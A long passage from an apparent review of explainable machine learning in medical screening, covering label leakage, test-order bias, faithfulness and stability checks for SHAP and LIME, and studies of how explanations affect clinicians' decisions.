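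According to the paper's methods section, the labels came from the ADI-R itself, because the research database had classified people with an algorithm that used their ADI-R scores in different areas of behaviour. The standard scoring adds up the answers in three areas and classifies a person as autistic if all three totals pass their cut-offs. The tree therefore predicted the result of an interview from answers in the same interview. This is a reasonable way to look for redundant questions, but the 99.9% accuracy measures agreement with the full interview, not with a clinician's overall judgement. The accuracy also doesn't show that the seven questions cover the most important signs of autism.

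The task was also easy. Because 92% of the people had autism, classifying everyone as autistic would have been 92% accurate, and one method reached 98.9% accuracy with a single question. In two other data sets, the seven-question tree correctly classified 1,975 of 1,976 people with autism but only 9 of 17 people without it. The other eight had all met the criteria for the autism spectrum on another instrument, so some of their labels may have been wrong. Either way, 17 people are too few to establish the tree's specificity.

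In 2015 another team tried to reproduce the result using a newer download of the same database and a separate, more balanced data set of 680 people. With the seven questions, the method again separated people with autism from those with the fewest signs of it, at a balanced accuracy of 99%. The original analysis had left out people between these two groups, such as those who narrowly missed the criteria. Including them lowered the balanced accuracy to 89%. In the separate data set, balanced accuracy was 80% with the seven questions and 87% with all the questions.

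The replication shows that the interview contained useful information beyond the seven questions. Its target was still the ADI-R classification, so it could not show how well either version identifies autism. The ADI-R's own scoring rule would by definition have achieved 100% on the same test.

### Labels from outside the questionnaire

Tartarisco, Cicceri and colleagues (2021), in *Use of Machine Learning to Investigate the Quantitative Checklist for Autism*, used the full 25-item Q-CHAT, but their labels did not come from a questionnaire cut-off. They compared 137 autistic children referred to clinics with 122 typically developing children in Italy. Random forests were 90% accurate and naive Bayes 89%, while a support vector machine, which looks for the best boundary between two groups, reached 95%.

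The most useful items were about whether the child responds to their name, makes eye contact and uses simple gestures. With these three items alone, naive Bayes was 84% accurate and the random forest 83%. Unlike a ranking on the public data sets, this result is evidence about how autistic toddlers differ from other toddlers.

This evidence is still limited. The analysis did not include children with other developmental conditions, so it does not show whether the items distinguish autism from, say, a language delay. Parents whose children have already been referred may also answer differently because they are worried. The paper is also inconsistent about how many cases naive Bayes misses, reporting a sensitivity of 82% in the text and 70% in a table of results for 52 test children.

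Later papers can also misstate where a label came from when they cite a result. The 2015 team tested a shortened version of the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule (ADOS), in which a professional observes the person's behaviour, and found a balanced accuracy of 94% in one comparison. Tartarisco and colleagues describe this as agreement with clinicians' best-estimate diagnosis, but the 2015 team had measured agreement with the ADOS's own classification.

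Ben Ammar and Karamti recommend that new work link questionnaire answers to confirmed diagnoses. They point to a 2025 study by Sollis, Wall and Washington that trained models on questionnaire-derived labels and tested them against clinicians' diagnoses in a separate group.

### Test orders as evidence of illness

Problems of this kind can remain even when the label is a clinician's diagnosis, because the features may also depend on what the clinician suspected. For example, the presence of a test result can predict illness, whatever the result is.

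Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured this effect in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. They examined 272 laboratory tests and whether patients were alive three years later. After adjusting for age, sex and race, they found that whether a patient had the test on record was associated with survival for 233 tests. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die. The other 22, which included tests typical of routine check-ups, were associated with better survival.

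In a study of deaths at two hospitals, the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test predicted survival better than the test result did for 118 of the 174 tests compared. Of the patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% survived. Survival was higher among patients tested at 4 pm, even when their count was abnormally low (93.0%) or high (91.4%). Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. The study's figures do not apply directly to screening, but doctors' decisions to order tests could affect any classifier that learns from routine records.

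### Missing results coded as normal

The running example shows how this information can end up in the attribution for a test result. Suppose doctors had already ordered a glucose test for 80% of cases and 30% of non-cases, and high results are as common as before among those tested in each group. The developer codes a missing result as "no high glucose". The table compares the correct weights of evidence with those naive Bayes would learn from this coding.

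| What happened | Share of cases | Share of non-cases | Correct weight | Weight with missing coded as "no high glucose" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested, high result | 48% | 4.5% | +2.37 | +2.37 |
| Tested, no high result | 32% | 25.5% | +0.23 | −0.61 |
| Not tested | 20% | 70% | −1.25 | −0.61 |

High glucose now has a weight of 2.37 instead of 1.39. The additional 0.98 is ln(0.80/0.30), the weight of evidence from the test order. A chart would attribute this 0.98 to glucose, although it comes from the doctors' suspicion. The coding also gives the wrong sign to a result that is not high. Someone whom doctors chose to test is slightly more likely than average to have the condition even with such a result, but the model counts it as evidence against the condition.

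If the clinic then used this model in a programme that tested everyone, the order would no longer be informative. The patient with high glucose, obesity and no family history would score 64% instead of the correct 40%.

Real data sets contain similar codes. Wall and colleagues converted the ADI-R codes for "not applicable" and "not known or not asked" to 0, the same code used for an absent behaviour. A tree trained on these data cannot distinguish a child who does not show a behaviour from one whose parent never answered the question. Some of the zeros in the diabetes data from the naive Bayes section also stand for missing readings.

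Using only patients with complete records can create a different bias, because requiring plenty of data tends to select sicker people. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Patients with severe illness had about five times as many days with laboratory results as the healthiest group, and nearly seven times as many days with medication orders.

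Filling in missing laboratory results does not necessarily hide which tests doctors ordered. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* used a separate model to estimate the missing results, but notes that the prediction model could still partly detect which tests had been ordered.

### Treatments that follow suspicion

Ben Ammar and Karamti list treatment decisions among the possible sources of leakage. If a doctor has already started treating a patient for a suspected condition, the prescription predicts the diagnosis very well, but it will not help find people whose condition nobody has suspected yet.

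If the running example's records included a drug for the condition, taken by 50% of cases and 1% of non-cases, its likelihood ratio would be 50 and its weight of evidence 3.91, almost three times that of high glucose. The prescription alone would identify half the cases in the old records, and 85% of the people taking the drug would have the condition. But it would identify nobody in a screening programme for people who have not been diagnosed or treated.

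The model would also become less accurate for the people being screened. Having no prescription has a weight of −0.68, so it would roughly halve everyone's odds. The score of the patient with high glucose, obesity and no family history would fall from 40% to 25%, even though having no prescription is not evidence about the patient's health in this setting.

### When attributions expose these problems and when they hide them

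Attributions are most useful for finding leakage when one feature has an implausibly large effect. For anyone taking the drug, the prescription would stand out in the explanation because its Shapley value is 4.32 on the log-odds scale, compared with 1.72 for high glucose. A developer could then check when the prescription enters the record and whether it would exist at screening.

A global ranking could make the same feature look ordinary. Only 5.9% of people take the drug, so its average absolute Shapley value is 0.51, compared with 0.67 for glucose and 0.44 for obesity. A random forest could also divide the importance among several signs of treatment, such as a prescription, a specialist's appointment and a follow-up test, so that none stood out.

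Leakage is even harder to see when every feature looks clinically sensible. Problems with eye contact or pretend play are plausible signs of autism, so a clinician who saw them near the top of a SHAP chart might trust the model more. The chart would not show that the answers to questions about these behaviours had also determined the label. Ubaida and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers "check whether the label can be computed from the features by hand".

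In the autism audit, the attributions showed that age dominated the model's predictions, but a reader could have taken this as a fact about autism. To recognise it as an artefact, the reader had to know that the toddlers had answered a different questionnaire and had a much higher rate of positive labels. Similarly, a large attribution for glucose would not show that part of it came from the decision to order the test. If the developer recorded that decision as a separate feature, the attributions could show its effect, but the model would still depend on doctors' past suspicions unless the developer removed both that feature and the coding that had concealed the decision.

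## Testing whether an explanation is faithful and stable

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computes. It is stable if it changes little when a team repeats the work with new data, another random seed or an equally accurate model. The team can test both before clinicians see the explanation, but it should test the model first, because a faithful explanation of a poor model only describes the model's mistakes.

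### Checking the model first

The team first decides what performance would be too poor to use, then measures discrimination and calibration on people whose data were not used in training, ideally from another clinic or a later year. In the running example, naive Bayes has an AUROC of 0.80, and its scores match the true risks because its assumptions hold in the invented population. A real model can perform well at the clinic where it was trained but badly at others.

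Calibration needs particular attention when developers have changed the proportion of cases in the training data. To help a model learn a rare condition, they often discard non-cases until half of the training patients are cases, which is called undersampling. In naive Bayes, this has the same effect as leaving out the prior log-odds, which makes the scores far too high. The weights of evidence stay the same, so a list of them would not reveal the error.

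A model can perform well because of label leakage, so good performance does not prove that it detects disease. Only an audit of the labels can rule out leakage.

### Models with known contributions

The most direct test of faithfulness uses a model whose contributions the team can work out independently. For the tree that starts with family history, the team can run its SHAP software on the example patient's referral and compare the output with the hand-calculated values of 0.56, 0.40 and −0.04. Any difference beyond rounding and sampling error points to a mistake in the software or its settings. Checking only that the values add up to the prediction is a much weaker test, because swapping the values for glucose and obesity would leave the total unchanged.

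Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023), in *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?*, applied this idea to 40 data sets, 20 of them for classification. They defined a feature's true contribution to the log-odds as its weight of evidence for naive Bayes, and as its coefficient multiplied by the patient's value for logistic regression. They ran LIME and KernelSHAP on the log-odds and used rank correlation to compare the order of the estimated contributions with the true order, ignoring signs. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. They expected the correlations to average above 0.7, with none below 0.5.

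LIME and SHAP both passed for linear regression, with averages of 0.89 and 0.92 respectively, but both failed for the two classifiers. The table groups the classification results by type of feature.

| Model explained | Method | 6 data sets with only numerical features | 14 data sets with some categorical features | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | LIME | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
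| Logistic regression | SHAP | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Naive Bayes | LIME | 0.60 | −0.06 | 0.14 |
| Naive Bayes | SHAP | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.23 |

Rahnama and colleagues conclude that nobody should trust these explanations in their current state for high-stakes decisions. Their results, grouped by feature type, suggest a narrower problem. The estimated order of features was little better than random for categorical features such as occupation, but often reasonable for numerical ones. On the Pima diabetes data, for example, LIME scored 0.74 and SHAP 0.54 for naive Bayes.

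SHAP's score is also low partly because the test treats weights of evidence as the true contributions, and these, unlike Shapley values, don't measure a finding against the population average. For someone with obesity but neither high glucose nor a family history, the largest weight is −0.75, for the absence of high glucose, followed by 0.69 for obesity. The exact Shapley values are −0.42 and 0.80, so obesity ranks first. This correct calculation would score only 0.5 on the test. The difference is unlikely to explain the whole failure, though, because Lemaire and colleagues found that weights and exact Shapley values usually produce similar rankings.

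The results also depend on the set-up. A 2021 preprint by the same team, *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, used classification data sets with the same names and reported much higher averages for naive Bayes, 0.55 for LIME and 0.40 for SHAP. On one census data set, LIME scored 0.72 in the preprint and −0.43 in the published paper. A team checking whether its own explanations are faithful should therefore run the test with its own features and settings instead of relying on a published average.

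Other comparisons also found errors. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* tested LIME, SHAP and three other methods on models with known additive contributions, and all five eventually failed. *A comparative study of additive local explanation methods based on feature influences* covered 304 data sets and a heart-disease example, and found that LIME and SHAP gave intelligible global explanations but imprecise local ones.

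An explanation method that passes a test on a simple model may still explain a forest incorrectly, because a forest can contain interactions that the simple model lacks. Failing the test is more informative. Rahnama and colleagues argue that a method unable to explain a sum of separate terms is unlikely to explain anything more complicated.

### Simulated data, shuffled diagnoses and planted noise

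With simulated data, the team decides which features affect the outcome, trains the model and checks whether the explanation includes them. A missing feature may mean that the explanation failed or that the model never learned the feature. The team can tell which by changing that feature in many simulated records and rerunning the model. If the scores don't change, the explanation correctly omitted it. Simulated data tend to have simpler distributions and interactions than patient records, so an explanation method that works on simulated data may not work on patient records.

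One test is to shuffle the diagnoses among patients, which destroys every real relationship between features and disease, then retrain the model and explain it again. A feature fails the test if its importance is about as large as before. In the deep tree from the section on random forests, the three real findings have a combined impurity importance of 0.031 and the random number has 0.149. With shuffled diagnoses and 1,000 people, the findings' combined importance falls to about 0.001 and the random number's rises to about 0.179. The random number ranked highest in the original tree, but only the three findings lose importance when the diagnoses are shuffled.

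This check does not show that the original diagnoses were sound. A questionnaire item that helped determine those diagnoses would also lose its importance after shuffling, and so would pass.

A related check is to scramble the model instead of the data, for example by shuffling the scores among a tree's leaves. If the explanation barely changes, it does not depend on what the model learned.

A team can check an importance ranking by adding random noise features before training and seeing which real features rank below them. The noise should include features with few values and with many, because impurity importance favours features with many values. One noise feature is not enough, since a useless real feature would outrank it half the time. With 20 comparable noise features, a useless feature would outrank them all only about 5% of the time. Independent noise cannot test how the method treats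 correlated features, but the team could test this by adding a copy of a real feature and seeing how the importance is divided between the two.

### Removing features and refitting

If the highest-ranked features carry the information that the model uses, a new model without them should predict less well. The team removes them, refits the model and compares the drop in performance with the drop from removing randomly chosen features. In the running example, naive Bayes has an AUROC of 0.800 with all three findings. Refitting lowers it to 0.675 without glucose, 0.768 without obesity and 0.779 without family history. These drops follow the same order as the average Shapley values.

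The team should remove overlapping features together, because a model refitted without one glucose test can use another that carries the same information. Even then, passing the test shows only that the features were useful to a new model, not that the original model relied on them.

Deletion tests avoid refitting the model by replacing features in one patient's record with their averages and measuring how far the score moves. They cannot detect the model's reliance on a feature if the patient's value is already average, because replacing it changes nothing. They can also rank the wrong method highest. For logistic regression, Rahnama and colleagues found that LIME came closest to the true contributions on average, but a method based on shuffling did best on the deletion test.

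### Resampling patients, seeds and background data

To test stability, the team can bootstrap the whole pipeline. It draws many samples of patients with replacement and repeats every step on each one, including filling in missing values, choosing cut-offs, selecting features, tuning, training and explaining. Repeating only the last step would hide most of the uncertainty. When the team splits a sample into training and test data, it must keep copies of the same patient together, or the model will be tested on patients it was trained on.

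The team can then report an interval for each feature's rank, such as the range that covers 95% of the samples. In the running example, the average absolute Shapley value is 0.44 for obesity and 0.34 for family history. In samples of 1,000 people, family history would rank above obesity about one time in five, and in samples of 200, it would do so about one time in three. A paper based on either sample size should not present the order of these two features as settled. Glucose would rank first in about 98% of the samples of 1,000.

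A result can be wrong even when its interval is narrow. The deep tree would rank the random number first in almost every sample, because the same bias favours it each time.

The team should test the effect of the random seed separately, by retraining the model on the same data with different seeds. If a forest's feature ranking changes from seed to seed, growing more trees can usually stabilize it. Some explanation methods also involve chance, so the team should rerun them on the same model.

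Marginal Shapley values depend on the background sample. In naive Bayes, the example patient's Shapley value for glucose is 1.72 when the background is the whole population. With a random background of 100 people, it would fall between 1.56 and 1.89 in 95% of samples, and with 1,000 people between 1.67 and 1.78. A larger sample does not help if it comes from the wrong population. If half the people in the background had the condition, the value would be about 1.34 for the same model and patient.

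### Equally accurate models

A clinic often has several models that perform about equally well. If their explanations for the same decision differ, the explanation reported depends partly on which model the developer happened to choose.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, March 2026) measured how often models that predict the same class rank features differently. The study trained a random forest, three kinds of boosted trees and logistic regression on 24 data sets, including diabetes, breast-cancer and heart-disease data. It compared the models' SHAP rankings for test records that all five put in the same class. Of 93,510 comparisons, 35.4% had a rank correlation below 0.5.

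| Models compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Two kinds of boosted trees | 0.71–0.73 |
| Random forest and boosted trees | 0.59–0.61 |
| Boosted trees and logistic regression | 0.41–0.43 |
| Random forest and logistic regression | 0.40 |

In 76.8% of comparisons, the two models had at least one different feature in their top three, which are the features readers notice most.

Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to the type of model, because trees can represent interactions that ordinary logistic regression cannot. This is plausible, but the study does not isolate the effect of model type, because it used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for logistic regression. When it used LIME for all the models on five data sets, the gap between tree–tree and tree–logistic agreement shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. Thackshanaramana attributes this to LIME's linear approximation, but using a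 single method may also have contributed.

The models also agreed less closely than the study's term "prediction-equivalent" suggests. If one model gives a patient a score of 55% and another gives 95%, both put the patient in the same class at a 50% threshold, but their attributions explain different scores.

In a further experiment, pairs of XGBoost models trained with different seeds had a rank correlation of exactly 1. The study presents this as evidence that training variation was not responsible. But XGBoost's default settings use every patient and every feature for each tree, so changing the seed probably produced the same model, and a random forest would have been a better test.

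Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score for individual patients' explanations, calculated as the average rank correlation among the models' explanations. When four models scored above 0.7, a fifth agreed with them 89% of the time, compared with 34% when they scored below 0.5. A clinic would need several models to use the score, and it would need to check the thresholds on its own patients because they came from the same data as these results. A high score shows only that the models agree, possibly because they all learned the same misleading pattern.

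### Class imbalance in lung-cancer prediction

Rai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data*, studied another choice developers make, the proportion of cases in the training data. They used UK primary-care records for 8,412 people with lung cancer and 1,390,070 without it, so 0.6% were cases. They trained a random forest, XGBoost and a neural network on equally sized training sets, with the proportion of cases ranging from 50% down to the original 0.6%. For 100 test patients, they compared each model's ten highest-ranked features with those of the same type of model trained on balanced data.

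Agreement fell as cases became rarer. At the original proportion of cases, fewer than 10% of the leading features kept the same position for all three models and both LIME and SHAP. In one patient's LIME explanation of XGBoost, the coefficient for age fell from 0.15 to 0.01.

The agreement measure is strict. If a new feature enters at the top and pushes the others down one place, agreement drops to zero because no feature keeps its position, even though the others stay in the same order. A model that predicts risks of around 1% should also have smaller coefficients than one that predicts risks of around 50%, because it has much less probability to divide among its features.

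The study doesn't show how much of the change came from imbalance itself, because among sets of equal size, those with a lower proportion of cases also contain fewer cases. If each set had 13,460 people, the largest size possible for a balanced set, the balanced set would contain 6,730 cases and the 1% set only about 135. Rankings learned from 135 cases would be unstable regardless of imbalance. The researchers also did not report comparing two balanced models trained on different samples, which would have shown how much rankings change from retraining alone.

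Rai and colleagues recommend balanced models as the reference for judging consistency, but they acknowledge that undersampling inflates the predicted probabilities. Raising the share of cases in the training data from 0.6% to 50% multiplies the odds by about 165, so a patient with a true risk of 1% would score about 63%. A ranking that differs from the balanced model's is therefore not necessarily worse. The AUROCs ranged from 0.61 to 0.73, and there was no external validation, so the models would need more work before a clinic relied on any of these explanations.

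### Disagreement and agreement between methods

Different explanation methods can also disagree about the same model. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and later studies often cite their measurements. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had often encountered such disagreements. The researchers defined six measures of agreement, including whether two explanations share the same top features, rank them in the same order and give them the same signs.

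They then compared six methods on criminal-justice, credit, news and image data. For a neural network trained on the criminal-justice data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several people. For news articles, most pairs ranked fewer than 10% of the top words in the same position. None of the data were medical, and four of the six methods rely on gradients, which trees don't have, so the results are weak evidence of how often LIME and SHAP would disagree about a forest used in screening. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, practitioners either settled disagreements by arbitrary rules, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them.

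Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) show in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* that additive methods differ in how they represent the non-additive parts of a model, such as interactions. Sarpong and Commey suggest checking that both methods explain the same output, use the same features and make the same assumptions about unknown features. The team should then rerun each method with more computation to measure its approximation error. A difference counts as a real disagreement only if it remains after these steps.

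Agreement between explanation methods is weak evidence that they are faithful if the methods share an assumption. In Krishna and colleagues' tests, the pairs that agreed most consistently were closely related, such as plain gradients and a smoothed version of them. LIME and KernelSHAP both run the model on artificial records, many of them unrealistic. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which a developer builds a model that discriminates on realistic records but not on artificial ones, so that both methods make it look fair.

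*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models in a way that lets developers control how much explanation methods disagree. Agreement between methods after such training would partly reflect the developer's choice, so it could not serve as an independent check.

### Why clinical plausibility is a poor test

Clinicians may trust an explanation because it matches what they know about the disease, even when the model is flawed, like naive Bayes with a copied glucose test. A well-calibrated model can also have a strange explanation, as the simulated kidney model does.

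The lung-cancer study used plausibility as one of its criteria, but its results show that a clinician who checks only whether the curves look plausible can miss inflated risk estimates and unstable feature rankings. XGBoost's predicted risk rose smoothly with age when the training data were balanced but moved erratically with the original proportion of cases. The smooth curve looked more credible, yet it reached almost 60% in a population where 0.6% had lung cancer. The random forest's patterns for age and smoking looked plausible with both sets of training data, even though the order of its leading features changed almost completely between them.

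Whether explanations help clinicians make better decisions is a separate question that needs tests with clinicians.

### A reporting checklist

In July 2026 Sarpong and Commey proposed ten items that any study using local feature attributions should report. The table applies them to naive Bayes in the running example, for the patient with high glucose, obesity and no family history.

| Item | Entry for the running example |
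|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | Naive Bayes for a population with 10% prevalence; log-odds of the condition for one patient |
| 2. Features and display | Three yes-or-no findings; signed values without rescaling |
| 3. Reference | The whole population, in which 19.5% have high glucose, 27.5% obesity and 22% a family history |
| 4. Value function | Marginal |
| 5. Calculation strategy | Exact formula: each weight of evidence minus its population average |
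| 6. Axioms | Efficiency, symmetry, null player and additivity all hold |
| 7. Approximation and uncertainty | No approximation error; with data from 1,000 people, the 95% interval for the weight of high glucose is 1.16 to 1.61 |
| 8. Sanity check | With 1,000 people, shuffling the diagnoses lowers glucose's average absolute value from 0.67 to about 0.07 |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Recording the patient as not obese lowers the log-odds by 1.10, as the Shapley values imply; obesity and family history swap ranks in about one sample in five |
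| 10. Known failure modes | Overlapping features would count twice; the values do not show causes |

With these entries, another team could reproduce and interpret the values of 1.72, 0.80 and −0.22. Sarpong and Commey present the list as a proposal, not an agreed standard. The list has no separate items for the model's calibration, its performance at other clinics, the source of the diagnoses or the referral threshold, so a screening study would have to add them.

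## What explanations do to clinicians' decisions, and what is required of them

An explanation can describe a model faithfully and still not help the clinician who reads it. It can also do harm by persuading the clinician to follow a wrong prediction. Many studies have asked clinicians for their opinions instead of measuring their decisions.

### Liking, trusting, understanding and deciding

Studies often treat four different outcomes as one. The table separates them and illustrates each with the patient with high glucose, obesity and no family history, whom naive Bayes flags for referral at a 20% threshold.

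| Outcome | How a study could measure it |
|---|---|
| Liking the explanation | Ask clinicians how clear and useful they find it |
| Trusting the tool | Ask whether they expect its scores to be right |
| Understanding the model | Ask whether it would still refer the patient without obesity (it would not, because the score would be 18%) |
| Deciding better | Compare referrals made with and without the explanation |

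Clinicians can like an explanation they do not fully understand. In the interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular staff strongly supported SHAP charts, although one clinician admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. Another approved because the top feature, a blood marker of heart strain, was the one they would have guessed. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a review of hospital staff's views, found that staff preferred whole-number percentages and thought decimals, negative values and totals other than 100% confusing. The example patient's Shapley values on the log-odds scale (1.72, 0.80 and −0.22) have all three faults.

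Clinicians' trust is also easy to mistake for benefit. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a SHAP-based report increased their trust in a model's predictions. The paper calls the survey results "strong validation" of its approach, though it adds that they are not prospective clinical validation. A report that made doctors trust every prediction, right or wrong, would have produced the same survey results. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* also reports high ratings, from five clinicians, but warns readers not to take them as evidence of clinical benefit.

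Clinicians' attitudes toward a tool only partly predict how they use it. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study of 223 dermatologists in which trust accounted for at most 24% of the variation in how much they relied on the model. Explanations do not always improve these attitudes. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, adding explanations to a model's output did not significantly change health professionals' satisfaction, trust or understanding.

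### A decision tree and a random forest compared

Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues (2025), in *On the role of explanations in machine learning prediction of nonalcoholic steatohepatitis*, asked whether medical practitioners prefer explanations of a readable model. Nonalcoholic steatohepatitis is an inflammatory form of fatty liver disease that can lead to cirrhosis. The study's random forest had an AUROC of 0.72 and its decision tree 0.64.

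Eleven practitioners, most of them gastroenterologists, took part. For each patient, they first saw the test results and the model's prediction and gave a diagnosis. They then saw an explanation, gave a diagnosis again and rated five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Both models' explanations included a SHAP chart and a written summary. The decision tree's summary also gave the cut-offs on the patient's path, so the study did not compare the path alone with a SHAP chart.

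The ratings did not differ significantly between the two models, but there were only 10 answers about the tree and 14 about the forest. If ratings had a standard deviation of one point, the 95% interval for the difference would extend about 0.9 points either side of the estimate. The study could easily have missed a difference that matters, and repeated answers from the same person make the interval less reliable. Babakov and colleagues recommend the forest because it is more accurate and its explanations were rated no worse. The first reason is sound, but a sample this small cannot show that the explanations are equally good.

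Babakov and colleagues also claim more in their abstract than their results support. They write there that explanations slightly increased the predictions' usability and trustworthiness, but in the results section they call the evidence inconclusive. Nobody rated the predictions without explanations, so the study could not measure an increase. Only the ratings for ease of understanding were clearly above neutral. The researchers collected diagnoses before and after each explanation but did not report how often the diagnoses changed, which would have been the best evidence of how explanations affect decisions.

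The researchers showed only correct predictions because they expected experts to recognise a wrong one and rate its explanation lower. This left out the cases in which an explanation could protect a patient.

Some of the tree's cut-offs, including those for platelet count and a liver enzyme, made little medical sense, yet no practitioner questioned them. Babakov and colleagues suspect that the practitioners looked only at which features appeared and whether each raised or lowered the risk. The lack of objections deserves a larger study.

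### When the model is wrong

A 2023 experiment with 457 clinicians tested whether explanations help them notice a faulty model. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely each of three causes was: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without a model, their diagnoses were 73% accurate. They then saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. Randomly chosen clinicians also saw explanations, which highlighted parts of the X-ray.

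| Model | Change in accuracy with prediction alone | Change with prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

With the biased model, explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Even a gain of 7.2 points would be less than two-thirds of the accuracy lost. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the highlighting visibly marked irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Healthcare Dive reported that nearly 67% of participants did not know models could be systematically biased. The researchers thought text might work better than images. A SHAP chart for tabular data names its features, but this experiment cannot show whether that would be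 enough.

Two smaller image studies also found that most of the benefit came from the model's predictions. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days without a model, 15.7 days with its predictions and 14.3 days with explanations as well. The last improvement was not significant, and some clinicians did worse with explanations. Confidence still rose slightly. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with predictions and to 88.5% with explanations as well, but the second gain was again not significant.

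There is less evidence from tabular data, which the three classifiers in the running example use. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot for a working group convened by the UK's medicines and medical devices regulator. Eight clinicians judged whether each of ten synthetic patients had a high or low risk of a heart attack, then saw a neural network's prediction, its confidence and a LIME explanation. The researchers included two wrong predictions.

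The clinicians' majority view differed from the model's in six cases, and they changed to the model's answer in five. The reported results imply that they changed in all four cases where the model was right and in one of the two where it was wrong. This would have raised their correct majority diagnoses from six out of ten to nine. But the remaining error was a high-risk patient whom they had originally identified correctly, and this is the kind of mistake that is most important to avoid in screening. Because the clinicians saw the prediction and explanation together, the results can't show whether the prediction or the explanation changed their minds.

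*Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* has the same problem. It asked 20 physicians to predict whether lung-cancer treatment would control the disease. When they had a model and SHAP charts, their sensitivity rose from 72% to 87% and their accuracy from 57% to 65%, while specificity fell slightly. The study compared this with having no model, so the improvement may have come from the model alone and not the charts.

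A study of COVID-19 patients gives a clearer warning about over-reliance. Orlowska compared SHAP, a tree-based explanation and a Bayesian network as ways to explain predictions of whether a patient needed hospital care. Clinicians followed the advice 86% of the time, although only 50% of the predictions were correct. If both figures cover the same answers, the clinicians must have accepted at least 72% of the wrong predictions. The published version, *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, cautions against generalising from its ten participants.

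Some results are more favourable. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes one that varied whether the advice was correct. In that study, clinicians given explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. The review also found that clinicians sometimes relied too much on the AI when they found explanations very reassuring or were short of time. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, accuracy also improved, but the researchers tested only correct advice.

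### How to measure appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. For a yes-or-no decision, a clinician's accuracy depends on both habits and on how often the model is right:

accuracy = c × A + (1 − c) × R

where c is the share of advice that is correct, A is the share of correct advice that clinicians accept and R is the share of wrong advice that they reject. In the following invented trial, the explanation makes clinicians more willing to accept any advice.

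| Measure | Prediction alone | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 75% | 90% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 50% | 10% |
| Accuracy if 80% of advice is correct | 70% | 74% |
| Accuracy if 60% of advice is correct | 65% | 58% |

The same explanation would help in a trial with an accurate model but do harm at a clinic where the model performs worse. Here, it improves clinicians' overall accuracy only if the model is right more than about 73% of the time. A trial that showed clinicians only correct predictions would find that their accuracy increased from 75% to 90%, but would not detect the harm. Trials should therefore report clinicians' accuracy separately for correct and incorrect predictions, not just overall.

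Clinicians who agree with wrong advice may not have relied on it, because they might have made the same mistake unaided. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* did not study explanations, but it shows how to allow for this by including a group in which the software generated suggestions but hid them from doctors. When doctors could see a wrong suggestion, their diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the wrong suggestion was hidden, their diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference was not statistically significant.

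Another way to separate agreement from reliance is to record each clinician's estimate before and after the advice. The weight of advice is the clinician's change divided by the change needed to match the model:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

A clinician who first puts the example patient's risk at 20%, sees the model's 40% and settles on 35% has moved three quarters of the way to the model's estimate, a weight of 0.75. The weight does not show whether moving was wise, so Nicolson and colleagues also counted reliance as appropriate if the clinician used a model estimate that was better than their own or ignored one that was worse. By this measure, 65.8% of responses were appropriate with predictions alone and 69.2% with explanations, a difference that was not significant.

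Wrong advice is harder to identify in screening. Of 100 people with the example patient's findings, 40 have the condition and 60 do not. At a 20% threshold, the clinic should refer all 100, since it cannot yet tell them apart. A trial that counted the 60 unnecessary referrals as wrong advice would score clinicians as correct for rejecting advice that followed the clinic's own rule. A better trial would plant a known fault, such as using the version of naive Bayes that codes missing glucose tests as normal and gives this patient a 64% risk instead of 40%. The trial should also count missed cases and unnecessary referrals separately, because the threshold implies that they are not equally harmful.

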